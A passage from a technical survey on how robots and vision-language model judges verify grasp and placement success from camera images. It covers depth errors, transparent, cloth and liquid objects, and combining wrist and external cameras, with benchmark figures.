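With a good view, even an older model can often tell whether a gripper is holding an object. For *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, Amargant, Hönig and Vincze (2025) took 518 photographs with the head camera of a Toyota household robot while the robot held out its arm and pointed the camera at its gripper. The gripper was empty in 158 photographs, held a rigid object in 150 and held a soft one in 210. The team compared two general-purpose VLMs with GraspCheckNet, a small specialised model trained on 12,000 synthetic images.

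| Gripper contents | GPT-4o | GraspCheckNet | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Rigid object | 95.3% | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Soft object | 78.1% | 82.9% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is about 0.90 when all held objects count as one class. It mistook 46 of the soft objects for an empty gripper, and 33 of those errors came from four items: a black glove, a kitchen cloth, a T-shirt and a hat. The fabric was visible but had no recognisable shape. Amargant and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depended on whether it could identify an object, rather than on whether anything at all was between the fingers, which would make these errors misreadings of what was visible.

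Models scored much lower on images from ordinary robot recordings. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) turned recordings of people steering robots into multiple-choice questions, including "Is this a stable grasp?" Open models from the LLaVA, Llama and Qwen families answered between 18% and 37% of the grasp questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five options. These scores are hard to compare with GPT-4o's yes/no results because the format is different and because a stable grasp requires more than having something in the gripper.

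The reference answers are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues derived them from sensor readings such as finger opening and force. Their rule for marking the moment of contact requires a closed, steady gripper and sufficient force. If a dataset has no force readings, closure is enough. A gripper that closed on air could then count as in contact, and a model's correct answer that it was empty might be marked wrong.

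Both studies used models that are now old. The newer models discussed earlier score better on whole attempts, but those scores don't separately measure how well the models judge whether the gripper is holding the object.

### Getting a better picture from the same cameras

The simplest remedy for a placing task is to end every attempt by moving the arm away in the same way, and then take the final picture. In the earlier example of 100 attempts with a carrot and a bowl, this would remove all eight errors if the camera can see into the bowl. It would also stop the ranking of policies from depending on where each one leaves the arm.

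Under an overhead camera, the arm should retreat sideways, because lifting the gripper brings it closer to the lens and hides more of the table. Suppose the camera hangs 100 cm above the table and a gripper 10 cm wide is 10 cm above the bowl. The gripper hides a strip 11 cm wide at table height, and lifting it another 40 cm widens the strip to 20 cm. For a low camera at the side, lifting the arm may be enough.

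Retreating doesn't help to verify a grasp, because the object moves with the hand. The robot can instead bring its gripper to a fixed position in front of the camera and turn it so that the gap between the fingers is visible. Amargant and colleagues mention such a pose as an alternative to finding the gripper in the image, but note that it interrupts the task and takes time. In *Learning to Place Objects onto Flat Surfaces in Upright Orientations*, the robot similarly turned its gripper about the vertical axis until it blocked less of the cameras' view. Neither motion is possible if the task requires the hand to stay in place, for instance to hold a door open.

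When flexible fingers cover an object, their shape can still show whether the gripper is holding it, as long as the camera is placed to capture them. Nair, Pakdaman and Plöger (2020), in *Performance Evaluation of Low-Cost Machine Vision Cameras for Image-Based Grasp Verification*, mounted a small camera on a gripper with flexible fingers so that the fingers were always in view. They trained a network on more than 4,000 images, and it classified 97% of frames correctly in tests with different objects, backgrounds and lighting. The network relied mostly on the fingertips and the curve of the fingers, which bend around whatever they hold. Stiff metal fingers don't bend this way, so the result may not carry over to the grippers on most laboratory arms.

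The judge can also compare pictures from before and after the grasp. If a carrot was on the table and is now gone, the robot has at least moved it, even if the hand hides it. Without an earlier picture, an empty gripper could mean that the robot placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up, as *VLM-DEWM* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments, VLMs that received only the current image consistently mistook a slip during transport for a successful placement and went on to the next step.

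An earlier image of the gripper holding the object shows that the robot picked it up, but the judge still has to find the object to tell whether the robot placed or dropped it. Comparing pictures from before and after the grasp requires a fixed camera, steady lighting and a clear view of the same spot in both. In a crowded bin, a failed grasp can push the target under other objects, and the two pictures may then look just as they would if the robot had lifted it out.

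## Depth and position errors from a single camera

A camera image doesn't record distance, which is why a carrot held over the bowl can look as if it is inside. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies *X* to the side of the lens's axis and *Z* in front of the lens appears at

distance from the image centre = *f* × *X* / *Z*

where *f* is a fixed property of the camera. Doubling both *X* and *Z* gives the same result.

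On a table, this mixes up height and distance. Suppose a block is at height *h*, and the line from the camera to the block slopes down at an angle *t* below the horizontal. Beyond the block, the line still has to drop by *h* to reach the table, and it travels *h*/tan(*t*) horizontally on the way. The block therefore appears over a point on the table that is farther from the camera than the point beneath it:

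shift = *h* / tan(*t*)

| Angle below horizontal | Block 1 cm up | Block 3 cm up | Block 10 cm up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.7 cm | 8.2 cm | 27.5 cm |
| 45° | 1.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 70° | 0.4 cm | 1.1 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 90° (directly above) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the camera points 20 degrees below horizontal, a block held 3 cm above the table in front of a plate can look as if it is lying on the plate, 8 cm farther back.

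The angle of the line of sight changes across the image. Under a camera hanging 100 cm above the table, a block 3 cm up and 50 cm to the side appears to shift by 1.5 cm, while a block directly below the lens doesn't shift at all. The second block's position over the table is therefore easy to read, but its height affects only its size in the image. With an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a 4 cm block on the table is about 22 pixels wide, and lifting it by 3 cm adds less than one pixel.

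### Which views confuse which relations

Most placement tasks depend on a few relations between objects, and each has a failure that looks similar from some angle.

| Success | Similar-looking failure | Confusing view | Clearer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot in the bowl | Gripper holds it above the bowl | Directly above | Side |
| Carrot in the bowl | Carrot sticks up from behind the bowl | Low, from the front | Directly above |
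| Block on a box | Block hovers just above the box | Directly above | Level with the top of the box |
| Cup above a tray | Cup stands on the table behind the tray | Slanted, from the front | Directly above |
| Two blocks touching | A gap separates them | Along the line through both blocks | Across that line |
| Peg fully inserted | Peg stops 2 mm short | Directly above | Level with the hole |

No single angle works for every row, which is the main reason to add a second camera.

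Whether the peg's 2 mm height difference is visible depends on the camera angle. A height difference *h* appears in the image as *h* × cos(*t*), so at 0.9 mm per pixel, the 2 mm covers about two pixels from 20 degrees and less than one from 70 degrees. However, a low camera can miss gaps along the table. A block 3 cm tall, seen from 20 degrees, hides the 8.2 cm of table behind it, including any gap between it and the next block. *ESI-Bench* (2026) uses such views to test AI agents on physical contact. It places two objects more than 5 cm apart and can start the agent at a viewpoint from which they appear to touch.

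### Depth cues in a single image

One image still contains some evidence of depth. Shadows are the most useful for judging contact, because the shadow of a block resting on the table begins at the block's base, while the shadow of a block held above the table often lies apart from it. But soft light may leave no clear shadow, and the gripper's shadow can cover the area where the block's shadow would fall.

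Size is a weaker cue. Moving a 4 cm block from 60 cm to 57 cm from the camera widens its image from 37 to 39 pixels, but a block 5% larger would look just as wide at 60 cm. Overlap shows which object is nearer but not by how much. If the near rim of a bowl covers part of a carrot, and the carrot covers part of the bowl's far wall, the carrot is between them, but it may still be hanging from the gripper. Blur rarely helps at this scale, because small camera lenses keep a wide range of distances in focus.

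Height in the image is another cue to distance. Objects farther away on a table appear higher up, so a judge can estimate an object's distance from where its base meets the table. If the object is held above the table, a judge that assumes it is standing on the table will place it too far back by *h*/tan(*t*). Here *h* is the height of the object's base above the table, and *t* is the angle of the camera's line of sight to that base, measured down from horizontal.

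### What depth cameras add

A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, for example by timing reflected light or comparing the images from two lenses. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (Saccon, Faraci and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 151 tabletop scenes. Six VLMs received one colour image and had to name the objects, locate them in the image and estimate how far each was from the camera. The true distances came from printed markers, which appeared only in a separate photograph.

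GPT-5.4 named 95.9% of the objects correctly, but its median distance error was 152 mm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest median error, at 97 mm, and a small Qwen model had the largest, at 414 mm. The six models averaged 192 mm. When a separate model outlined each object and Depth Anything 3, which estimates depth from ordinary images, supplied the distance, the average fell to 71 mm. With a depth camera, it was 12 mm.

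These figures don't show how often a model's verdicts would be wrong. If a model puts both the carrot and the bowl 15 cm too far away, it can still judge correctly that the carrot is in the bowl. The test also measured distance from the camera, not the gap between two objects.

A depth estimate that is off by 12 mm can still distinguish a carrot in a bowl from one held 10 cm above it, but it can't reliably show that a peg has stopped 2 mm short. Some errors were much larger than the median. The root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was between 84 and 119 mm even with the depth camera. *World Action Agent* notes that depth noise and calibration errors often decide whether a placement succeeds. Glass and polished metal cause further errors, and a depth camera can't see behind the first surface any better than a colour camera can.

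### Detecting "in" and "on" from colour and depth

Scalise, Thomason and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Success Detection using Static Object Data*, tried to detect whether one object had landed in or on another. A robot arm with a depth camera on its wrist photographed a target object from a fixed position, dropped a second object from 3 cm above it, then returned to take another picture. A small network received the differences between the two colour images and between the two depth images, at 64 × 48 pixels.

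Another version also received stored photographs of both objects and people's written descriptions of them, such as "small black sphere". The team trained the networks on 191 pairs of objects, with five drops each, and tested them on 60 pairs of unfamiliar objects for each relation. In some versions, the team first trained the part that handles the stored data on people's guesses about which objects could go in or on others.

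| Information used | Accuracy for "in" | Accuracy for "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Camera and stored object data | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Camera and stored object data, trained first on people's guesses | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Stored object data alone, trained first on people's guesses | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Always the most common answer in training | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The paper's headline gain of 57 percentage points compares 0.77 with the 0.20 in the last row. That baseline was so low because it always gave the most common answer in training, which was the rare one in the test. Always giving the other answer would have scored 0.80 for "in" and 0.68 for "on", higher than anything in the table, although nobody could have known that without the test labels. The stored images and descriptions themselves added 6 points for "on" and nothing for "in", and scores typically varied by 5 to 10 points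 between training runs of the camera-based versions.

For "in", the stored data did as well alone as with the camera. It predicts what usually happens when a robot drops one object over another, so it helps when a marble in a cup is too small to see, but it can't be used to tell that a particular marble bounced out. The experiment could hardly expose that weakness, since each pair of objects received one label for all five drops. The stored data also caused errors. People thought a banana could balance on a can, so the network judged that it had, but the robot couldn't place it steadily enough.

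### How well vision-language models judge spatial relations

Early VLMs had trouble with much simpler questions. The benchmark What's Up (2023) found frequent errors on questions about basic positions, and BLINK (2024) included questions about which of two points was nearer the camera. SpatialVLM (2024) and RoboSpatial (2025) attributed the problem partly to a lack of spatial examples in training, and supplied more.

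Scores have since risen a lot. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, gets 84.7% on BLINK's depth questions and 90.2% on its spatial relations questions. RoboSpatial remains harder for small open models, which score between 42% and 66% in *Metric-Bench* (2026) and *SPARC* (2026). On the newer *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answers 82.1% of single-image questions correctly, scoring 85.8% on direction and 77.3% on distance.

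Some of this success comes from a shortcut, which is to treat the object higher in the image as farther away. Min and colleagues split the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the farther object was also higher in the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 81% of the questions and clearly lower in 11%. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was clearly lower. More spatial training didn't reliably fix this. After training on two million examples, a small Qwen model improved from 62.3% to 65.7% on the whole benchmark, but its accuracy on the questions where the shortcut fails fell from 32.6% to 24.0%. Another small model, NVILA, improved on those questions from 27.1% to 41.1%.

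Lifting an object is such a case, since the object moves up in the image without moving away from the camera. The benchmark doesn't test held objects, but a judge with this bias would tend to confuse "above" with "behind".

In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested newer models on a wider set of relations, using computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. The models judged statements about whether one object was closer, taller, touching another, between two others or narrow enough to fit through a gap. For half of the statements, measuring the flat picture gave the wrong answer. In one scene, a cube covered 132 pixels and a gap covered 60, but the cube was much nearer to the camera and would have fitted through easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not fit.

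The table gives results for the medium difficulty level. The "gap" is accuracy when the flat picture gives the right answer minus accuracy when it gives the wrong one.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Gap, all relations | Gap, fitting through | Gap, fitting through, with measurements and depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21 points | 32 points | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35 points | 65 points | 17 points |
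| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 25 points | 45 points | 20 points |

The last column gives the models' results when they also received exact pixel measurements and the distance of each object as text. When given each object's true coordinates on the ground and a precise definition of each relation, they judged 99–100% of the statements correctly. They could therefore reason about the layout but had trouble recovering it from the picture.

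The results for fitting through a gap are the clearest, because all the misleading "touching" statements involved hidden contact and many of the misleading "between" statements were borderline. The models ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort, the difference for fitting through a gap fell from 32 to 10 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading statements rose from 33% to 57%.

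Dan also had the models draw each scene from above. All three compressed the scene along the viewing direction. Relative to its width, GPT-5.5's typical map at the medium level had 61% of the true depth, the same as a map copied straight from the picture. Claude Opus 5.5's had 83%. A judge that compresses depth this way could easily mistake a near miss for contact.

Showing the models a depth map as a second image reduced the overall gap by only 4 to 8 points, but showing them an overhead map of the scene left a gap of about 5 points. A robot's software can draw an overhead map from its depth camera's readings and show it to the judge, although real readings would be less exact than Dan's.

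### From ERQA scores to centimetres

Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (October 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering). *SPARC* lists 48.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. ERQA's multiple-choice questions combine images and text (*ABot-ER*, 2026) and cover robot states, actions, movements and spatial facts (*Spatial Memory Agent*, 2026). A model only has to choose the best option, so the score doesn't measure its depth or position errors in centimetres.

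Models can be very good at judging rough layout and much worse at judging exact positions. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.8% when it matched images to positions on a grid, but 64.9% of the waypoints it chose for the robot were appropriate. For Qwen3.5-plus, the figures were 93.3% and 17.5%.

High scores on spatial benchmarks don't guarantee accurate verdicts on task success either. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026) reports strong results for a small robotics model on 22 visual and spatial benchmarks. When Navasardyan and colleagues used that model as a judge in FailBench, its balanced accuracy was 0.54. A general-purpose model of similar size scored 0.53, so the result may reflect the limits of small models more than anything specific to Argon.

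Tests of placement itself also give less encouraging results than ERQA, though they use older or unspecified models. In *VISOR* (2026), VLMs graded how well a robot had done a task. The best result was 48% correct grades, for putting one object on another, and the models did even worse at judging the gap when a robot had to move one object near another.

*Task Success Prediction for Open-Vocabulary Manipulation Based on Multi-Level Aligned Representations* (Goko, Kambara et al., 2024) tested whether models could tell from before-and-after pictures if a household robot had carried out instructions such as "place a mug in front of the banana". The models scored between 48% and 60%, while five people averaged 79% on the same pictures. Better models could close much of that gap, but the people's errors suggest that some pictures didn't show whether the robot had succeeded, or that phrases such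 as "close to" were too vague.

Rao's own robot demonstration gives Argon a wrist-camera image with a calibrated 2 cm grid drawn over it, rather than relying on Argon to estimate centimetres from a plain image. The prompt also marks the point where the fingers will close and offers a command that lowers the object until it makes contact. The grid helps, but it is correct only at one chosen height. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees and an object is 3 cm above that height, its position on the grid is 3 cm off.

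## Transparent, shiny, soft and liquid objects

A carrot is easy to judge. It is opaque, it keeps its shape, and its dull surface scatters light in every direction, so it looks much the same from any side. Glass, steel, cloth and water each lack at least one of these properties, so they can mislead a judge even when the camera is well placed and nothing blocks the view.

Much of the research on these objects measures how well robots handle them, for example how often a grasp succeeds. This doesn't measure how accurately a judge can assess the outcome, since a robot may usually fail to fold towels while a judge recognises every failure.

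### Glass and metal

A colour image of a clear bowl mostly shows whatever is behind the bowl. A carrot on the table behind it can therefore look as if it is inside, even from angles where an opaque bowl would hide it. A polished steel bowl reflects nearby objects, so a carrot still in the gripper can look as if it is at the bottom of the bowl.

Depth cameras often do worse. Many of them project infrared dots onto the scene and record it through two lenses side by side. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

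distance = *f* × *b* / shift

Here *b* is the distance between the lenses. With an *f* of 554 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart, a surface 50 cm away shifts by 55 pixels and one 60 cm away by 46. If the dots pass through a drinking glass 50 cm away and land on a surface 10 cm behind it, the camera measures a shift of 46 pixels and gives the glass's distance as 60 cm. Depth cameras that time the light's round trip can make the same error, because their light also passes through glass.

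Polished metal reflects a depth camera's light mostly in one direction, usually past the lens, so the camera gets no depth reading. Sometimes the light reaches the lens after bouncing off a second object, and the longer path makes the metal seem too far away. *Teaching robots how to grasp transparent, shiny objects* (Spice, 2020) describes the resulting shapes as flat or full of holes.

Missing readings are less dangerous than false ones because software can recognise them, whereas a false reading looks like any other number, but both can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose a rule checks whether a glass is on a tray by comparing depth images from before and after the attempt. If the camera measures the tray through the glass, the two images match and the rule returns a false failure. If the camera stores missing readings as zero, a highlight can look like a change of half a metre. In experiments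 by Scalise and colleagues, the camera-only network failed to detect a screwdriver that had landed in its target, because the shiny tip distorted the depth image.

### Filling in the missing depth

Depth completion uses the colour image to repair the depth image. *ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore and colleagues, 2019) does this for transparent objects with three neural networks. One marks the pixels that belong to a transparent object, another estimates which way each part of the surface faces, and the third finds the edges where depth jumps. The method then discards every depth reading on the transparent object, including plausible ones, and computes a new surface that joins the remaining readings, follows the estimated slopes and jumps only at the detected edges.

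To find the true depth, the team photographed clear objects and then replaced each with an identical spray-painted one. On these real images, the average depth error was 29 mm for shapes the networks had trained on and 22 mm for new ones.

A recent successor, *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), corrects a depth camera's readings of transparent objects. On TransCG, a set of real images of such objects, the camera gave no reading for 19% of the objects' pixels and was off by an average of 32 mm on the rest. MIR-Depth makes a first estimate, compares it with candidate distances both close to it and across the whole scene, and refines it in eight steps. This reduced the 32 mm error to 5.6 mm. A completion method designed for opaque scenes left the error at 32 mm because it treated every camera reading as correct.

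Without further training, MIR-Depth's average error on four other datasets ranged from 33 to 122 mm. The largest average exceeds the 100 mm between a carrot in a bowl and one held above it.

Fu and colleagues point out that a clear object in front of a uniform background may have almost no visible edges, so even a person couldn't work out its exact shape. When the background is patterned, the network can mistake a pattern seen through the glass for part of the object's shape, as *TransGraspNet* (2026) describes.

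Filling in missing depth data helps robots pick things up. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called LingBot-Depth by hiding 60–90% of each depth image and having the model reconstruct it from the colour image and the remaining depth. The table compares its grasping results with ClearGrasp's.

| Method | Object and gripper | Successful grasps, raw depth | Successful grasps, completed depth |
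|---|---|---|---|
| ClearGrasp | Clear objects, two fingers | 12% | 72% |
| ClearGrasp | Clear objects, suction | 64% | 86% |
| LingBot-Depth | Steel cup, robot hand | 65% | 85% |
| LingBot-Depth | Clear cup, robot hand | 60% | 80% |
| LingBot-Depth | Toy car, robot hand | 45% | 80% |
| LingBot-Depth | Clear storage box, robot hand | could not grasp it | 50% |

Each LingBot-Depth percentage comes from 20 attempts, so the gains of four grasps on the two cups could be due to chance. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *HDCNet* that grasp success rose by up to 60% for clear and reflective objects. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) turned a video-generating model into a depth estimator, which led to more successful grasps than rival estimators did on reflective, translucent and matte tabletops.

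These figures don't measure a judge's accuracy. A grasp planner needs the outer wall of the glass, which completion restores, but a judge often needs to know what is inside. Some of the "false" readings that completion removes are measurements of the contents. ClearGrasp may also give an arbitrary depth to an area completely surrounded by a depth edge, such as the mouth of a glass, because it can't tie that area to its surroundings. A judge that uses completed depth should therefore keep the raw depth and the colour image too.

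### Towels and cables

A rigid block's position and rotation can be described with six numbers, three for each. A towel has no such short description because every part of it can move separately. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) notes that small contact errors can grow into large changes of shape. A judge therefore can't infer a good fold from correct arm movements. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) lists this mistake among its robots' typical failures on various tasks. The robot completes a movement and counts the task as done.

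From above, a neatly folded towel can have the same outline as one whose lower layer is bunched up, because the top layer hides the lower one. A cable pressed into a clip can also look the same from above as one lying across the clip.

General-purpose models are still poor at handling cloth. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), four leading models averaged 36% on cloth tasks and 68% on pick-and-place. None of them folded a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally, Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol left the layers misaligned. Policies trained for folding do much better. *DeMaVLA* (2026) reports that its policy folded towels successfully in 100% of attempts, compared with 55% for the general robot policy π0. These success rates depend on what the scorer accepts as a fold.

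One common measure compares the cloth's outline with a target shape:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

Overlap changes little when edges are slightly misaligned. If a robot is supposed to fold a 60 cm towel in half but folds it 1.5 cm past the middle, the ends are 3 cm apart, which anyone would notice. But the outline is 31.5 cm long instead of 30 cm, so its overlap with the correct outline is still 30/31.5 = 95%.

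Average overlap can obscure differences in success rate. In *Language-Guided Long Horizon Manipulation with LLM-based Planning and Visual Perception* (2025), the success rate on one simulated folding task was 80% for an older method and 94% for the new one, while average overlap rose only from 89.1% to 92.3%.

*DeformGen* (2026) needs no fixed target position to check whether a robot has folded a cloth into a triangle. The simulator draws the smallest triangle that encloses the cloth's final outline. The outline must have three or four corners, its overlap with the triangle must be at least 0.72, and the cloth must fill at least 80% of the triangle. The last two measures are equal because the triangle encloses all of the cloth, so any fold that meets the 80% threshold also meets the 0.72 threshold.

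An unfolded square fills only half of its smallest enclosing triangle, so the rule correctly rejects it. But the rule doesn't check size, so it would accept a square folded diagonally and then in half again. It would also accept a crumpled cloth with a neat triangular outline. Counting corners doesn't help much either, since a rectangular towel has four visible corners both before and after a fold in half.

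*DeformGen* counts a rope as threaded through a clip if it crosses both the upper and lower planes of the clip in at least 30 of the last 100 frames. This threshold tolerates flicker in the measurement, but a rope that slips out after the first 30 of those frames still counts as a success.

Graded rubrics capture more of what people care about. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) scores trouser folding on grasping, spreading or alignment, folding, compactness and regularity. Full success requires a compact, stable and regular result with no large unfolded part sticking out. A partly completed fold earns partial credit, and twisting the cloth or dragging it far away loses credit. The same total can therefore describe quite different results. Scorers may also disagree about what is "regular", and they can't see the inner layers or tell from a single image whether the fold will spring open.

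A low camera at the side can show some of what an overhead view misses. At 0.9 mm per pixel, two 4 mm towel layers make an edge about nine pixels high, which is enough to distinguish a flat fold from a bunched one if the bunching reaches that edge. The robot's arms should also move away before the image is taken. In *Instant-Fold* (2026), the arms sometimes blocked much of the overhead camera's view during the second fold.

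### Liquids

A judge has to convert a fill level into a volume to tell how much a robot has poured. Pouring 50 ml raises the level by 1 cm in a straight glass 8 cm wide, but by only 3 mm in a bowl 14 cm wide. An opaque mug hides the level from the side. *See the Glass Half Full* (2017), which set the task of estimating how full a container is from one image, therefore allowed "can't tell" as an answer when asking whether the contents of one container would fit into another.

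Clear water in a clear cup shows little more than a faint line at the surface, and Deng and Chen (2026) found in *RadarEye* that a depth camera often fails on it too. Reflections leave gaps in the depth data at the surface, and light bends as it enters the water. Seen from straight above, the bottom of a cup holding 10 cm of water appears about 7.5 cm below the surface, so a stereo camera may report a level that is neither the surface nor the bottom.

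Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, were the first to have a robot pour set amounts using camera images as feedback. They heated the water to about 93°C so that a thermal camera could locate it, then used the thermal labels to train a network to find water in ordinary colour images. A second network estimated the volume from a series of these detections. The robot stopped pouring when the estimate reached the target.

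Over 30 pours into two mugs and a bowl, Schenck and Fox's robot missed the target by 38 ml on average. This average includes errors in both estimating the volume and controlling the pour. The networks had trained on the same three containers. Schenck and Fox note that a difference of 50 ml was hard to see even for a person looking from the robot's position.

Later work removed the need for hot water. In *Self-supervised Transparent Liquid Segmentation for Robotic Pouring* (2022), Narasimhan, Zhang and colleagues photographed coloured liquid, which is easy to outline automatically, and used a generative model to make it look clear. This gave them training images of clear liquid with known outlines. *PourIt!* (2023) also estimated the liquid's approximate 3D shape from a single image.

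Deng and Chen measured how accurately sensors tracked the water level while a robot poured. The median error was 2.1 cm for a depth camera and 0.35 cm for a radar mounted above the cup. In the 8 cm glass, those errors would be about 105 ml and 18 ml.

VLMs may also compare liquid levels when they should compare amounts. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) shows a model matching the levels in two glasses and concluding that the quantities were equal. But the level depends on the glass's width, so 200 ml stands 7.1 cm high in a glass 6 cm wide and 4 cm high in one 8 cm wide.

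Video doesn't necessarily solve this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowVLA* that the images may hardly change during a steady pour, even as the cup fills. They had several policies pour 100, 200 or 300 g of water from a coffee pot and weighed the water poured. They counted a pour as complete if the robot grasped the pot, poured without spilling too much and put the pot back safely.

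| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it and poured within 10% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (no force sensing) | 21.7% | 2.9% |
| ForceVLA | 45.2% | 10.7% |
| FlowVLA | 64.2% | 53.7% |

These results measure handling, but they also show how much a judge can miss. A judge that recognised every completed pour but did not measure the amount would report a 45% success rate for ForceVLA, when only 11% of its attempts met the target. FlowVLA gets much closer to the target by estimating the poured mass from force readings as well as images.

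Instructions can make judging easier by lowering the standard. *WorldOracle* (2026) uses coloured water and has its judge check single key frames of a pour. The instructions let the judge rely on the strongest visible cue, which can be liquid in the target cup, a stream, a changed level or just a correctly tilted cup. A correct tilt doesn't show that any liquid came out. The judge counts a spill only if a coloured puddle is clearly visible on the table, so it would miss water that ran off the edge and out of the frame.

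Liquid keeps flowing while the robot turns the container upright, so *RobotWorld* (2026) starts checking the result of its simulated pouring test only once the bottle is within 30 degrees of upright.

### Reading gauges and sight glasses

Models are much better at reading instruments. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) tested Google's robotics model on pressure gauges, digital displays and level indicators, including sight glasses (windows that show how much liquid is in a tank or pipe). It read 86% correctly, compared with 23% for its predecessor and 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Its score rose to 93% when it could zoom in, mark points on the image and run code to calculate the reading from the spacing of the marks.

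This accuracy is for reading an image, with no handling involved, and reading an instrument is easier than judging a pour. Manufacturers design instruments to be readable, with a printed scale and a needle or level that stands out. The reading usually changes slowly, so the robot has time to take a sharp picture from close up. Even a sight glass, where the model must correct for the camera's angle, shows the liquid in a fixed window. A laboratory can make a pour more like an instrument by dyeing the water and marking the target level on a clear cup, but the mark won't show how much water missed the cup.

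## Combining wrist and external cameras

A second camera helps a judge only if it shows something that the first one misses. At the end of a placement, that depends on whether the arm is still over the target. If a robot puts a carrot in an opaque bowl, three common cameras show roughly the following:

| Camera | While the gripper is over the bowl | After the arm has moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | The back of the gripper, which hides the bowl | The inside of the bowl |
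| Low, at the side | A carrot hanging from the fingers, if it is above the rim | The outside of the bowl, and anything sticking up in it or behind it |
| Wrist | The fingertips and whatever is between or just below them | Often only the table, because the camera moves with the arm |

The overhead image is usually enough once the arm is out of the way. Success is harder to judge when the recording stops while the gripper is still near the bowl. If the gripper doesn't block the overhead camera's view, the image may show the carrot within the bowl's outline, which means the carrot is either in the bowl or above it. If the side camera also shows nothing hanging above the rim, the carrot must be in the bowl.

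Combining the two views only works if both images come from the same moment. If the external image is half a second older and the arm moves at 20 cm per second, the gripper has moved 10 cm between the two images. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) gave robot policies out-of-date, missing or contradictory camera images. Five of the six policies were more sensitive to changes in the wrist view than in the external one, and contradictions were hardest to handle when the two views disagreed about position. A judge given such images could have similar trouble.

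An extra view can also be distracting. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) tested policies with wide or narrow wrist cameras, with and without a camera on the robot's head. The head camera helped when it showed parts of the layout that the wrist cameras missed. In some other cases, a broad, uncropped head image mostly added clutter.

### Giving one model all the images

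The simplest way to combine cameras is to give all their images to one VLM and label each image with its camera and time, as RoboJev does. The model can then use one image to interpret another, but this setup doesn't require it to.

In FailBench's grapes episode, the grapes looked held from the first camera but lay on the table in the other two views. The judge received the first and last images from each camera. Navasardyan and colleagues report that it still answered "success" and that its written reasoning described the grapes as "inside the gripper jaws".

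The view that seems to show the grapes between the jaws should count for less than the other two, because an object that appears there could be anywhere along the camera's line of sight, including on the table behind the jaws. If another camera shows the grapes on the table, clear of the jaws, the gripper isn't holding them. One such view would have been enough to reject the first impression that the gripper held the grapes, and the model had two. The model therefore misread the views it had, and a fourth camera might not have prevented the error.

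In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) joined all the images into one large picture, with a row for each camera and a column for each moment. This suits models that accept only one image, but it can lose detail. If a model shrinks every input to 448 × 448 pixels, four views in a two-by-two grid get only 224 × 224 pixels each. A gap that would be two pixels wide if each view were sent separately would then be one pixel wide.

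In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the format and number of views. Guardian is a judge based on the open model InternVL3-8B and trained on about 36,000 examples of correct and faulty robot plans and actions. To create failed actions in a simulator, the team altered successful ones, for example by leaving the gripper open or making it miss the object. For real recordings, they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one. During training, Guardian randomly received either one or four views of each simulated action so that it wouldn't depend on a particular viewpoint.

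The table shows its accuracy in judging actions, averaged over the test datasets.

| Images | Joined into one picture | Kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Several views | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Extra views added 5 points when the images were joined and 11 when they were separate. The averages include at least two datasets with only one view, RoboFail and RoboVQA, so the gain on the others may have been larger than 11 points. Differences in training could also explain some of the gain, but probably not much, because Guardian always judges plans from a single front image and its accuracy on plans rose only from 0.82 to 0.84.

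Guardian still makes mistakes that extra views might be expected to prevent. It detected 76% of failed actions, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. On UR5-Fail, the three-camera dataset that includes the grapes episode, it classified a grasp as successful even though the robot had failed to pick up the plate.

Pacaud and colleagues also had a person check Guardian's written reasoning on 100 three-camera examples from UR5-Fail. In 75% of Guardian's errors, the first mistake was in describing the images. In the rest, it described the images correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

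### Merging separate verdicts

Another option is to judge each camera's images separately and combine the verdicts with a rule. The obvious rule is a majority vote, but it can fail when most cameras are blocked.

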